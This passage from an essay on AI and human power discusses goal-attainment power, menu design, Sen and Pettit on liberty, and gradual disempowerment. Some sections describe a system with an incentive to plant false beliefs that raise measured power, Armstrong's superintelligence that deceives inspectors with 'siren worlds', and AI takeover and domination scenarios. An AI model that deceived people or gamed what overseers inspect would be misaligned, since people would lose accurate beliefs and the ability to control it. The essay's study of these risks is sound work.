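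The permanent list does not guarantee that she learns anything. At the Hungarian panel, a system that translates every label immediately raises her power to 6 bits without a course, but leaves her abilities unchanged. Her power would fall back to 3 bits if the system stopped working. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach people useful skills, though they describe this as an intuition and have not proved it. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will break down at each step. The power she would have without it then counts in its calculations, which makes the course worth more.

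That suggests two tests, one without the assistant and one with a goal that nobody trained the person for. If she has learned something, she should still do better in both. If the assistant has only made her easier to predict, the improvement should disappear.

### When the system misjudges her

Everything so far assumes that the system knows how well she chooses. Suppose it believes that β is 3 and offers the 19 options that would suit such a person at ζ = 2. The table compares what she gets with what the best menu would give her:

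| Her true β | Chance of getting what she wants, with 19 options | Power with 19 options | Best menu | Power with the best menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.7 bits | 6 options | 1.1 bits |
| 3 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 19 options | 2.4 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 3.4 bits | 54 options | 3.8 bits |
| 5 | 89% | 3.9 bits | 147 options | 5.2 bits |

An error of 1 in either direction loses about 0.4 bits, so the formula gives a designer no general reason to choose a shorter menu when unsure.

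One of the two errors is easier to notice. A person whose true β is 2 gets the wrong outcome seven times in ten and will probably complain. Someone whose true β is 5 gets what she asks for nine times in ten and may never learn that the system withheld 128 other outcomes she could have used.

The system could detect its mistake by comparing its predictions with her results. It predicts that she will succeed about five times in ten, so nine successes would suggest that it has underestimated her. But counting successes requires knowing what she wanted each time, and a goal-free system is supposed to work without that information.

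A short menu also provides less evidence about a person's β. With two buttons, a person with β = 3 errs about five times in 100 and a person with β = 5 about once, so the system would need far more observations to tell them apart than it would with a longer menu. At ζ = 2, the system offers a person only one button if it believes her β is below about 0.88. With one button, she can't make a mistake or show that she would have managed with twenty, so nothing she does at the panel can correct the estimate.

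Her ability may then come to match it. A child who never encounters stairs doesn't learn to climb them, and an adult who never compares insurance plans stays bad at it. Heitzig and Potham note that a model used to make decisions will sometimes have to make *performative predictions*, which are forecasts that affect what they forecast. They suggest asking the model counterfactual questions instead. For example, a designer could ask how well people would choose if the system had not shortened their menus.

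The design also gives some protection against overconfidence, because the system only softly maximises power. It picks each action with a probability that rises with the long-term power it expects to result. If it had to choose between panels of 19 and 147 buttons, estimated β at 3 and considered only the person's immediate power, it would rate the longer panel 1.3 bits worse. With the system's own parameter set to 1, it would still choose the longer panel 29% of the time. Some people would then have a chance to show that they could use the longer panel, while others would get a panel that really was too long for them.

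Heitzig and Potham's warning about convenient but inaccurate models applies to both overestimates and underestimates. Overestimates are convenient because they raise the calculated power. If the system assumes that β is 5 when the true value is 3, it offers 147 options and calculates that she has 5.2 bits of power, when she really has 1.1. Training that rewarded high calculated power could therefore favour models that overestimate people's abilities.

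Underestimates are more likely to be convenient for whoever runs the system. A company that doesn't want to support 147 options, or a government that doesn't want people to have them, could point to a low β and say that the shorter menu empowers people more. The formula would support that claim if the estimate of β were accurate. One safeguard would be to let people see and challenge the estimate. Heitzig and Potham think their proposed penalty for false expectations would also encourage the system to share its model of human behaviour with the people it describes, which would help with this.

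### Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

A pessimist about human learning could say that the gap between what people can do and what they could learn to do hardly matters in a superintelligent environment, because no person could learn to use the important options. Chess is a small test of this claim, since programs have long played far better than people.

Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues reported such a test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025). AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its internal workings for ideas that seemed new to human chess and found positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas.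 All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The winning moves were always available to the grandmasters as nominal options. After the lesson they found more of them, so at least some options that only a superhuman system had been able to find became effective for people. A measure that treated the players' ability as fixed would have missed this change.

But four players are a very small sample, and without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice with unusual puzzles. The study also did not test whether the players won more games. The researchers kept only ideas they had first managed to teach to another program, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so lessons are easier to check in chess than in medicine or politics.

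The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world. A beginner would need many years of training before the same lessons were useful to her, and she might reasonably prefer to spend those years on something else. A measure that counted everything she could learn would include grandmaster chess, fluent Hungarian and a surgeon's skill together, although she has time for perhaps one of them.

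## Can an AI system make options usable by explaining, sorting or choosing?

Most drivers could not explain how their brakes work. Stopping the car is still an effective option for them, because they know that pressing the pedal slows the car, and it does so nearly every time. People may likewise be able to live well in a superintelligent environment without understanding it, provided it has good controls.

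This is the best reason to think an AI system could make a huge number of options usable, but brakes have several features that a much more capable system might lack.

Drivers get a lot of practice and see the results immediately. If a control has worked 300 times in a row, a person can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, as long as the next use resembles the earlier ones. A village might ask for a new water system once in a generation, and its wells might take ten years to dry up, by which time nobody can take the request back.

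A brake pedal does one thing in one way, but a woman who asks an AI system to "cut my heating bill" leaves the method open. A more capable system would find more methods, including turning off the heating in the room where her father sleeps. To prevent that, she would have to foresee which method it would use or list everything else she cares about.

Drivers also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics who do understand brakes. If no person understood an AI system, nobody could do that job for its users, though other AI systems might do part of it. A brake also works the same way whoever is driving, whereas an AI system that models its user could behave differently when a task is more important or when nobody is likely to check. Its record on small tasks would then be weaker evidence of how it would handle large ones.

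The comparison with cars therefore works best when people repeat a task, soon see the results, and can undo them. Someone who makes a request only once needs another reason to expect the right response, such as a promise about what the system will do.

### Labels that bind the system

Heitzig and Potham argue that a system that maximises people's power would announce how it will respond to what people do, and commit itself to responding that way. A reliable label on a button is a commitment of this kind.

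They support this with a proof about an extreme case. One person, who never errs, deals with a system that can bind itself to a complete plan, and she thinks it might do anything it has not ruled out. The main argument is as follows:

1. Work out the plan that the system would follow if it made no commitment.
2. Suppose it commits to that plan. Its behaviour stays the same, so if she also behaved as before, she would reach each goal exactly as often.
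3. She now knows the plan, so she can choose the best response to it. Her chance of reaching each goal therefore rises or stays the same.

This shows that committing to the plan is at least as good as making no commitment. Heitzig and Potham also claim that no other commitment would be better, but the example with two unlabelled buttons in their 2025 paper seems to contradict this. If the system secretly plans to do task A for one button and task B for the other, her power is −1 bit at ζ = 2. If it does A whichever button she presses, her power is 0 bits, so without commitments this is the better plan. Committing to it would leave her power at 0 bits, while labelling the buttons, which commits the system to the other plan, would give her 1 bit. A system should therefore choose its plan assuming that she will know it, instead of choosing a plan first and announcing it afterwards.

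In the model, a commitment removes the other actions from the system's later options. Promises in ordinary life rarely do this, since a company can change its software overnight. Short labels also leave out exceptions. She can't tell from "Waters the garden" what happens during a drought, when the town has banned hoses. If the system follows the label strictly, it breaks the ban, and if it makes an exception, the button is less predictable than she thought.

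### Grouping many goals under a few buttons

A capable system could follow far more plans than anyone could fit on a panel. Heitzig and Potham consider a system that has only *k* buttons and can assign one plan to each. If a person knows the plans and never errs, she presses whichever button is best for her goal, so her chance of reaching goal *g* is

C(g) = max over i of C(g | plan i), where i runs over the k buttons.

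The system wants the set of plans that gives her the most power. There are usually too many sets to check, so they suggest an approximation similar to *k-means clustering*, a common method for sorting data into groups:

1. Pick *k* goals at random and start a group with each.
2. Find the best plan for each group.
3. Move every goal to the group whose plan serves it best.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

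For example, suppose a household robot has two buttons, and its owner might want a clean kitchen, a clean living room, a cooked dinner or a laid table. If one button makes the robot clean both rooms, the other makes it cook and lay the table, and each goal has a 90% chance of success, her power is 1.70 bits at ζ = 2. If one button instead makes the robot clean the kitchen and cook, the two jobs interfere with each other. If those goals each have a 50% chance of success and the other two still have 90%, her power falls to 1.08 bits.

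The method groups goals that the robot can achieve with one plan, which may not match how people think. It could put "charge the car" and "make the guest bed" under one button because a single plan does both, and the owner might never remember which button that was. A designer could correct for this by testing how often people press the right button and using those figures instead of assuming people never err.

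The system may also serve unusual goals poorly. Suppose ten goals share a button, and the system can either give nine of them a 90% chance of success and the tenth a 10% chance, or give all ten a 70% chance. The formula gives the first plan a higher score, 2.9 bits against 2.3, so someone with the tenth goal would need another way to ask for it.

### When should the system ask "are you sure?"

Even with clear labels, people sometimes press the wrong button, so a system may do better to ask for confirmation. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for this, a person gives an order and confirms it k − 1 times, with a chance ε of a slip each time. If all her answers agree, the system obeys, and otherwise she starts again. Her discounted chance of getting the right task is

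C = γᵏ · p / (1 − γᵏ · q),

where p = (1 − ε)ᵏ is her chance of answering correctly every time, and q = 1 − p − εᵏ is the chance that her answers disagree.

At a 10% error rate and γ = 0.99, one request is best, as in the earlier example. Ignoring delay, a second request would raise her chance of getting the right task from 98.8% to 99.9%, but it would raise the average number of answers she must give from 2.4 to 4.1.

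The best number of requests depends on how often she slips. With the same γ, *C* is:

| Error rate | Obeys at once | Asks once | Asks twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| 48% | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.499 |

A careful person does best without any requests to confirm an order. Someone with an error rate of 30% does best with two. Someone whose answers are almost random fails to confirm correct orders so often that a second request does more harm than good.

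These figures measure only how soon she reaches her goal. A system that also values her power in later months has another reason to delay anything irreversible, because she keeps the choice until it acts. It might therefore ask more often than she would like, but it would eventually obey, because otherwise she could never reach her goal.

The calculation also assumes that a mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time because she misunderstands the task, she will confirm the same mistake. One request then gives 0.882, slightly worse than obeying at once. The villager who wants to keep her wells full would confirm "divert the river" as often as the system asked. To help her, the question would have to include new information, such as "This will dry up the western wells within ten years. Do you want to go ahead?"

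### Do explanations help people catch bad advice?

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, writes that to choose rationally, people need justified beliefs about their options, the possible results, how likely each result is and how much they would value it. AI systems can help with all of these. Someone choosing a restaurant might learn from an AI system that a nearby place serves shellfish, that shellfish can cause an allergic reaction, that roughly 3% of people have the allergy, and what a reaction is like.

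This assumes the information is right. Villiger sets aside bias and error in AI systems, and assumes users can roughly judge how accurate a system is. Explanations matter most when these assumptions fail, because they might help a person notice that the advice is wrong. But they might also make her more willing to follow it.

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments, one of which is better for her, and an assistant recommends the better one 80% of the time. The following figures are invented to show the difference between a persuasive explanation and an informative one:

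| Explanation | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Chooses the better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Informative | 90% | 40% | 84% |

Persuasive explanations lead the patient to accept nine bad recommendations in ten instead of seven, but an experiment that recorded only the last column would conclude that they help. She would do even better, at 80%, if she always obeyed. If the assistant were right only 40% of the time, the persuasive explanation would lower her success from 46% to 42%, while the informative one would raise it to 72%. A good experiment therefore has to include bad advice on purpose and count how often people reject it.

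The chess experiment and the study of conversations with Claude provide only indirect evidence on this. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's solutions, but nobody tested whether they could spot a bad one. Claude users who had apparently come to believe something false gave favourable ratings, which suggests that people often fail to notice bad information, but Sharma and colleagues did not compare answers with and without explanations. Villiger also cites preliminary evidence that ChatGPT's advice can influence people as much as a human expert's.

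An explanation should help most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. An employee who would never have compared forty insurance plans can quickly check the statement "this plan costs $600 more and can save you at most $500". The villager cannot check a groundwater forecast this way, because even if the reasoning is laid out clearly, she might have to take every number on trust. In a superintelligent environment, people could be unable to check many explanations.

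### Useful false beliefs

Goal-attainment power depends on what people do, so a false explanation can raise it as much as a true one. Heitzig and Potham concede that this holds for beliefs about other people, as with the two farmers who share a stream. They say it is unclear whether such deception is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's total power.

The same incentive could extend to beliefs about the physical world. Suppose the villager might want either to keep the wells full or to irrigate the eastern fields. A true explanation of the groundwater is hard to follow and gives her an 80% chance of reaching whichever goal she chooses. If the system instead falsely told her that the eastern channel is poisoned, she would have a 95% chance of keeping the wells full but only a 5% chance of irrigating the fields. At ζ = 2, the truth gives her 0.36 bits and the lie −0.14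 bits, so the system has a reason to be honest.

A long list of goals therefore protects her from lies that help her reach only one of them, but not from a lie that helps her reach them all. If the system told her that the banks of the channel collapse after a week of use, she would divert the river only briefly when she wanted to irrigate, and leave it alone otherwise. With a 95% chance of reaching either goal, she would have 0.85 bits, more than if she knew the truth. She might not discover the harm until she had to judge a proposal to rebuild the channel.

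Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false expectations about other people, which would not cover the story about the banks. A broader penalty would require estimating people's beliefs about everything. It would also have to allow useful fictions, such as the picture of a folder on a phone. The phone contains no folder, but the picture does not mislead anyone about what tapping it will do. The villager, by contrast, has a false belief about what will happen if she lets the water run.

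### Who chooses when a system makes the list?

Suppose a system sorts through all 1,024 outcomes and shows a person 19 of them. Choosing one of 1,024 outcomes takes 10 bits of information, and choosing one of 19 takes log₂ 19, or 4.2 bits. So her choice supplies at most 4.2 of the 10 bits, and the system supplies the other 5.8 by deciding what to show.

This calculation assumes that the system would show the same 19 outcomes whatever she wanted, so the system does most of the choosing. If she first types "garden" and the system lists the 19 outcomes that match, her words help make the selection. If about 54 searches each led to a separate list of 19, she could reach any of the 1,024 outcomes, and all 10 bits would depend on her, even though she would still see only 19 outcomes at a time.

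Many real lists fall in between, because a system builds them from what it knows about a person's past. Villiger cites an estimate that about 75% of what people watch on Netflix comes from its recommendations. He argues that choosing from such a list can be rational, because searching takes time. A person should stop when the best film she has found is worth more to her than what she could expect from searching further. But to judge this she needs some idea of what else she could find, and she may have learned most of what she knows about films from the same list.

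Villiger also describes a problem, raised by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, that a system that predicts tastes can become more accurate by changing them. If a viewer is lukewarm about thrillers and the system keeps recommending them, she may grow to like them, since people often come to prefer what they see repeatedly. The recommendations then match her tastes partly because they helped shape them.

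Sorting is more clearly helpful with the dominated insurance plans, because a system can mark them as worse without knowing anything about the employee's health or attitude to risk. Marking them is better than removing them, because a few employees may still have a reason to want one.

Other lists should change when the person wants something different, but not when the only change is in what the selector would gain. If a shop changes its list of kettles because one manufacturer has raised the commission it pays, the shop is using the list to steer customers. People also depend less on the selector if they can see why it left something out and can ask for the rest.

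### Options that look good because a system selected them for it

Sorting may fail even when the selector has no interest in the result. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains how in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He imagines a malicious superintelligence that can only propose possible futures for people to inspect. It will faithfully bring about whichever future they approve, so it can do harm only by choosing what to show them. It therefore designs a *siren world*, a future that seems irresistible on inspection but contains terrible suffering where people will not look.

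Armstrong then argues that a siren world could turn up without a malicious AI. If such worlds are possible, a search through every possible future for the one people rate highest could find one. It could also find what he calls a *marketing world*, where nobody has deliberately hidden anything terrible but everything serves to impress the inspectors. People there might announce their happiness in case someone was watching, which people in a truly happy world would not do.

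The danger grows with the size of the search. For illustration, suppose one possible future in 100 is acceptable, one in a million is a siren world, and a siren world always gets the highest rating if the search includes one:

| Futures searched | Chance of choosing a siren world | Chance of choosing an acceptable world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
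| 100,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 37% |

Searching a thousand futures works very well, but searching a million is worse than searching a hundred. Armstrong therefore recommends limited searches, such as choosing at random among the futures that people judge good enough, or considering only the results of 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million futures. He thinks a set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions switches on another system that optimises for ratings. But at the rate assumed in the table, 33 million random futures would include about 33 siren worlds, so his conclusion depends on how rare such worlds really are, which nobody knows.

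The argument also depends on most of the highest-rated options being deceptive. If excellent futures were rated just as highly and were far more common, a longer search would do little harm. A siren world has to contain both its horrors and the means of hiding them, which might make it rarer than a good one. Armstrong considers this objection but answers that marketing worlds would still outscore good ones, because good ones are not designed to impress. This is plausible when inspectors see only a small part of something vast, but less so for a kettle, which a buyer can take home and use.

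Sharma and colleagues tested a small search of this kind, in which a preference model chose among only 32 answers at a time. The result was harmless, which fits the idea that a short search is fairly safe, but it provides no evidence about a system that could search billions of options or design new ones to suit the person rating them.

### Having wishes carried out or holding the controls

A system could skip the list and choose for her. Whether this reduces her freedom depends on a distinction that Sen drew in 1983 and Pettit (2001) develops in *Capability and Freedom*. A person has *direct* liberty when her own choice decides what happens. She has *indirect* liberty when what happens is what she would have chosen, even if somebody else does the choosing. In Sen's example, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know she would refuse it, although they think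 it would improve her chances. Sen thought that this serves her liberty, and that it is inadequate to look only at who exercises control.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which people benefit only from what they actively achieve. Pettit replies that Sen's view requires no such effort, because a person's preferences can be decisive without her acting on them. On that account, someone with more options than time could let an AI system choose her food, insurance and train tickets, and be no less free if it reliably chose what she would have chosen.

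But Pettit also thinks that someone who prefers A to B and gets A is free only if she would have got B had she preferred it. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Goal-attainment power includes a similar condition, since it counts every goal a person might have, not just her present one.

Pettit adds a condition that Sen did not state. A person's preferences should be decisive whether or not somebody more powerful happens to like her. A servant with a kind master may get everything she asks for, but she could lose it if he changed his mind or she stopped flattering him. Goal-attainment power would not reflect this dependence if the system correctly predicted that the master would stay kind. The same problem arises with an AI system that carries out people's wishes only because its owner currently wants it to. A binding commitment that the owner could not withdraw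 would help.

The measure differs from Sen's view in the case of the unconscious patient. Before she falls ill, she can sign a document that accepts or refuses the treatment, which gives her 1 bit of power. Once she is unconscious, she can no longer change that decision, so her power is 0 bits. A system that maximised her measured power would count this drop as a loss. On Sen's view she loses no liberty, because the doctors still serve it by following her instructions.

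People benefit from choosing for themselves partly because they notice mistakes and change their minds as they choose. Some people also value choosing for its own sake. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that in standard economic theory, a consumer who loses every option except the one she would have picked is exactly as well off as before. By that standard, an AI system that always picked what she would have picked would leave her no worse off. But Sen separates her freedom from her well-being. Losing the other options can reduce her freedom even if she would never have taken them.

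How much to delegate may also depend on the kind of choice. Villiger distinguishes three:

- In an *easy* choice, a person could in principle rank her options, and a system can save her time and errors. Choosing between insurance plans is easy in this sense, even though most employees got it wrong.
- In a *hard* choice, the best options are on a par, meaning that none is better than the others but they are not exactly equal either. Two careers might be like this. The person gives herself a reason by committing to one, and a system can help her reflect but has no hidden preference to discover.
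- In a *transformative* choice, she cannot know what an option is worth to her until she has taken it, as perhaps with having a first child. Villiger argues that a system cannot calculate this for her either, because the necessary data do not exist.

The argument for letting a system choose is strongest when it only has to work out what follows from wishes a person already has. In hard choices, a system that chose would replace a commitment that was the person's own to make. In transformative choices, it could describe how other people felt afterwards, but the widow who could have her grief erased would still not know whether she should want that.

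Even for easy choices, a person who delegates needs a way to take back control. Pettit says she has *virtual* control if she leaves an arrangement alone because it gives her what she wants, and would change it if it stopped doing so. That requires her to notice when it stops. Most of the employees in worse insurance plans stayed in them year after year, though they were free to switch, and they might take just as long to challenge a system that chose badly for them.

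## Could people lose their say over a world that offers them more options?

Suppose a town of 10,001 voters has to decide whether its last open land becomes a park or a reservoir. An AI system takes over the decision and also gives every resident twice as many personal options, all clearly labelled and easy to use. Each resident can now do more with her evenings and her money, but no longer has a say over the land.

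In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes incapacitation from disenfranchisement. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a good life, for example to find food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The residents have suffered a small version of disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Bales applies disenfranchisement to the whole species, so humanity would not count as disenfranchised under one human dictator, although nearly everyone would have lost their say.

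Goal-attainment power hardly registers the residents' loss. Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's chance of success by averaging over everything other people might want. If each of the other 10,000 voters is equally likely to favour either plan, one resident's vote raises the chance of the plan she prefers from 50% to 50.4%. With the park and the reservoir as the only goals and ζ at 2, the scores are:

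| Who decides about the land | One resident's power | The town's power as a group |
|---|---|---|
| The residents vote | −0.98 bits | 1 bit |
| The system tosses a coin | −1 bit | −1 bit |
| The system always builds the park | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last column is for the town as a single chooser, with all residents voting for the same thing. Replacing the vote with a coin toss lowers each resident's score by about 0.02 bits, while doubling her reliable personal options raises it by 1 bit. If the system always builds the park, her score even rises, because the formula gives higher scores when outcomes are more certain, but the residents could no longer get a reservoir if they all wanted one.

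The calculation assumes that other people's wishes are unrelated to hers. Neighbours often want the same things, and when they do, each gets her way far more often. Heitzig and Potham note that a designer could also measure the power of groups, using goals that people pursue together, but their main formula combines only individuals' scores. It gives most weight to whoever has least power, which protects people from falling behind their neighbours but does not protect what they can do together.

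### How influence can shrink as options grow

Before turning to AI systems that seize power, Bales mentions another possibility. AI systems in more and more settings might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it and meaningfully shape what happens. He does not develop the idea, but the argument might go like this:

1. As AI systems do more of the work in an economy or a government, the results of a person's choice depend more on how those systems respond to it.
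2. People can foresee only the first few responses.
3. So her choice still settles what happens at once, but not the later results she meant it to have.
4. Meanwhile, AI systems can keep adding options whose immediate results are clear and pleasant.
5. So personal options can multiply while people's influence over the direction of events shrinks.

For example, a town council might cut the tax on small shops to keep its high street shops open. If AI systems set the rents, they might raise rents by the same amount within hours, and the shops would close anyway. The council would still control the tax rate exactly, and could have more taxes to choose from than ever, but it could no longer use them to keep the shops open.

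Complexity alone would not have this effect, because designers can make complicated parts produce a simple result, as in a car's brakes. An AI system could likewise commit to keeping the shops open and adjust to whatever the landlords did. The argument is strongest where many systems pursue different aims and none is responsible for the overall result.

### How far ahead does an option work?

Suppose a council can choose a policy meant to lead to either of two results. Each year there is some chance that AI systems respond in a way the council did not foresee, after which the two results are equally likely. If that chance is *r*, the council's chance of getting the result it intended after *t* years is

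p = ½ + ½ · (1 − r)ᵗ.

| Years ahead | r = 10% a year | r = 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 52% |
| 10 | 67% | 50% |
| 20 | 56% | 50% |

If "fairly reliably" means nine times in ten, the policy is an effective option for results up to about two years away in the first case and about four months away in the second. The council still has the same two policies, but it can reliably achieve fewer results with them as its surroundings become harder to predict.

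People rarely have to choose once and wait, though. A driver on a winding road doesn't need to see past the next bend, because she can turn the wheel when she gets there. Suppose the council's policy has a 5% chance of going off course each year, and the council then has a 90% chance of correcting it within a year. The policy will be on course about 95% of the time, however many years pass. So long-range foresight matters most when a choice is irreversible or when nobody can tell that things have gone wrong. The villager who diverts the river has both problems, since her wells take ten years to dry up.

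Measures of power can easily miss the loss of distant options. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month, a goal a person is certain to reach in 20 years has a discounted chance of about 0.09. At ζ = 2, about 124 such goals add as much to her score as one she can reach today. Heitzig and Potham also include her power in later months, but they score each of those months the same way. Someone who always had many options for the current week but no influence over the next decade would therefore score well every month.

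### Outcomes whose value nobody can know beforehand

A person facing a transformative choice, such as whether to have a first child, may foresee exactly what will happen and still not know what it will be worth to her. Villiger distinguishes these choices from easy and hard ones. The idea comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argued in 2014 that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Parenthood may also change what a person values. Someone who loved parties may come to prefer a quiet evening at home, and standard decision theory does not tell her how to weigh her current wishes against her future ones.

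She could ask people who have children, and an AI system could consult far more of them than she could. Villiger doubts that this would be enough. Decision theorists put numbers on how much a person values things, but one person's scale has no fixed relation to another's, so she can't compare a stranger's number with her own. Verbal ratings are easier to compare, though people may mean different things by "liked".

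A system could also learn about her in particular. Some bioethicists have proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, which would use a patient's emails and social media posts to estimate which treatment the patient would want. A version for parenthood might detect that she watches many videos of babies. But it would need a rule such as "people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more", which would come from data about other people. Villiger also considers a chatbot trained on her writing, then altered to simulate her as a parent. He sees no reason why talking to it should help her more than talking to a real parent who used to be much like her.

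His objection to the predictor seems too strong. Every forecast about a person generalises from something, even a forecast that she will like a restaurant. If the predictor had been right about 95% of people similar to her, she would have good reason to listen. But even perfect accuracy would not settle whether her present or her future values should decide. Villiger says AI cannot answer this because it is a question about what ought to count.

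In a superintelligent environment, people may have to make choices without testimony from anyone who has lived with the result. Billions of people can describe having children, but nobody could describe life after a procedure that an AI system invented last week. A whole society could face the same problem in deciding whether to let AI systems run its economy, since none of its members would have lived that way and doing so might change what they valued. A trial in one town would at least let some people report what it was like. Without a trial, people could reliably bring the new arrangement about, but they could not base their choice on knowing it was better.

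### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an attempt by AI systems to seize power. They call this process *gradual disempowerment*. Governments, markets and cultures serve people's interests partly because they have always needed people to work, spend, fight and think. If AI systems do these things better, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to keep people satisfied.

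The process is economic, cultural and political. Companies replace workers and then managers with AI, so people make fewer economic decisions. AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, which affects what they want. Officials rely on AI systems to draft and apply laws, until the state runs efficiently with little need for citizens to take part. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. For instance, people with little economic power find it harder to influence politicians.

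All of this could happen without anyone having fewer personal options. In a podcast interview published by Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares people's position with that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Kings went from having absolute power to being figureheads with little freedom to act. A duke in 1912 could take a train, telephone London and have an operation under anaesthetic, none of which his ancestors could do. But the House of Lords, where he sat, had just lost the power to block most laws and could only delay them.

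The comparison has weaknesses. English kings lost power through conflict. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled from an invading army. Most people also think it was good that kings and dukes lost power, since other people gained it. History therefore offers some evidence that a group can grow richer while its influence declines, but little evidence that this could happen to all of humanity without a fight.

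*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI systems with the right aims could handle many problems better. This might increase people's effective control over their situation, just as a patient with a good surgeon has more control over her health than one who has to operate on herself.

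Defenders of the argument reply that it matters whose aims the systems would have. An AI system in a tax office might faithfully serve the office without serving taxpayers or even the minister in charge. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. People could similarly be the official owners and rulers of an AI-run economy but have very little say in how it runs.

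One reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* commented that *corrigibility*, meaning roughly that an AI system lets people correct it, would solve the problem. It would help, because people could change course once they noticed something wrong. But suppose ten firms each have a perfectly correctable AI system, and any firm that slows its system down loses its customers to the other nine. Each owner can correct her own system, but slowing it down alone would put her out of business. The owners would need an agreement or a law to slow down together, and corrigibility does not provide one by itself.

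*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people could not deal with such problems as they emerge. That depends on what bargaining power they still have. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Voting power does not depend on anyone's usefulness at work, so it might last longer, provided officials still carry out the result.

The most detailed of these criticisms comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios extend present trends but leave out how people would respond to them. The only feedback these scenarios include makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies.

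He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, people who expected to lose their say might organise against AI long before they lost it. Jedlička uses *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives.

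This makes a smooth decline less likely, but conflict might still leave most people with less influence. The growth of personal options could also weaken the opposition. Residents who have just lost their vote on the land may not protest if the same system has halved their rent and doubled what they can do at weekends. Neither side of this dispute has good evidence on how people weigh personal gains against a share in common decisions.

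### Findings that only an AI system can use

An AI system can gain influence through research without trying to. Heitzig and Potham concede that their own design allows this, and they give the example of a robot that shares findings only it can understand.

Suppose an AI system and the person it serves can each reach eight goals, which is 3 bits of power. The research produces 1,016 findings, each of which makes one more goal possible, and she understands eight of them. She can now reach 16 goals and the system can reach 1,024, so her power has risen by 1 bit and the system's by 7. The objective adds up only human power, so it counts her 1-bit gain and gives no weight to the system's 7-bit gain.

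The objective rewards explanation, since she would gain another bit if the system taught her 16 more findings. But it doesn't discourage the system from pursuing findings it could never explain, as long as the research also helps her a little.

The gap matters mainly because the system's extra abilities might well affect her. Bales uses *domination* to mean one party having illegitimate power over another. He thinks that sufficiently capable and numerous AI systems that controlled crucial military and economic systems would plausibly have such power over people, even if they never used it. As with the servant of a kind master, goal-attainment power would fall only if the system predicted that someone would use the AI systems' power over people. A person could therefore have more options each year but a weaker guarantee of keeping them.

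### Can people control work they check but do not understand?

Software developers could face a mild form of this problem. Suppose AI systems start writing code for a team, and the number of proposed changes to its program doubles. The developers still accept the same share of the changes and later undo the same share.

The steady rates are reassuring in one respect, because many careless changes should eventually have raised the share that developers had to undo. But the team now adds twice as many changes, and if it spends no more total time on reviewing, each proposal gets half the attention it used to. Developers also undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, so the rates would look the same if the program worked well but nobody on the team could explain it any more. A better test of control would be whether developers can predict what their program will do in a new situation,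 or change it without help.

Mathematics allows much stricter checks. Suppose an AI system produces 700 manuscripts, each with a proof that a computer can check. If an expert needed two weeks to read each manuscript, reading them all would take one person about 27 years and a hundred experts over three months. A proof-checking program can test every step against the rules of logic in far less time. A mathematician who trusts the program can know that a theorem is true without following the argument.

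She does have to understand what the theorem states. The program checks a statement in a formal language, and that statement may differ from the one in the manuscript's title. For example, a slip in a definition could mean that no objects of a certain kind exist. The program would then accept a proof that every such object has a remarkable property, because any claim about every member of an empty set is true.

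Checking a theorem also gives her less than understanding it would. She can use the theorem, as engineers have long used theorems whose proofs they never read. But if she doesn't know why it holds, she may be unable to adapt the method to the next problem, while the AI system that found it can. She also has little influence over which problems the system works on unless she can judge where its methods might lead.

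So checking preserves people's control over whatever they can state precisely and test independently. This covers a good deal of mathematics and some software, but much less of politics or medicine. A system could prove that a plan keeps the villager's wells full in a model of the groundwater, but if the model leaves out a layer of clay, the proof doesn't show that her actual wells will stay full.

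### Institutions already steer what no individual understands

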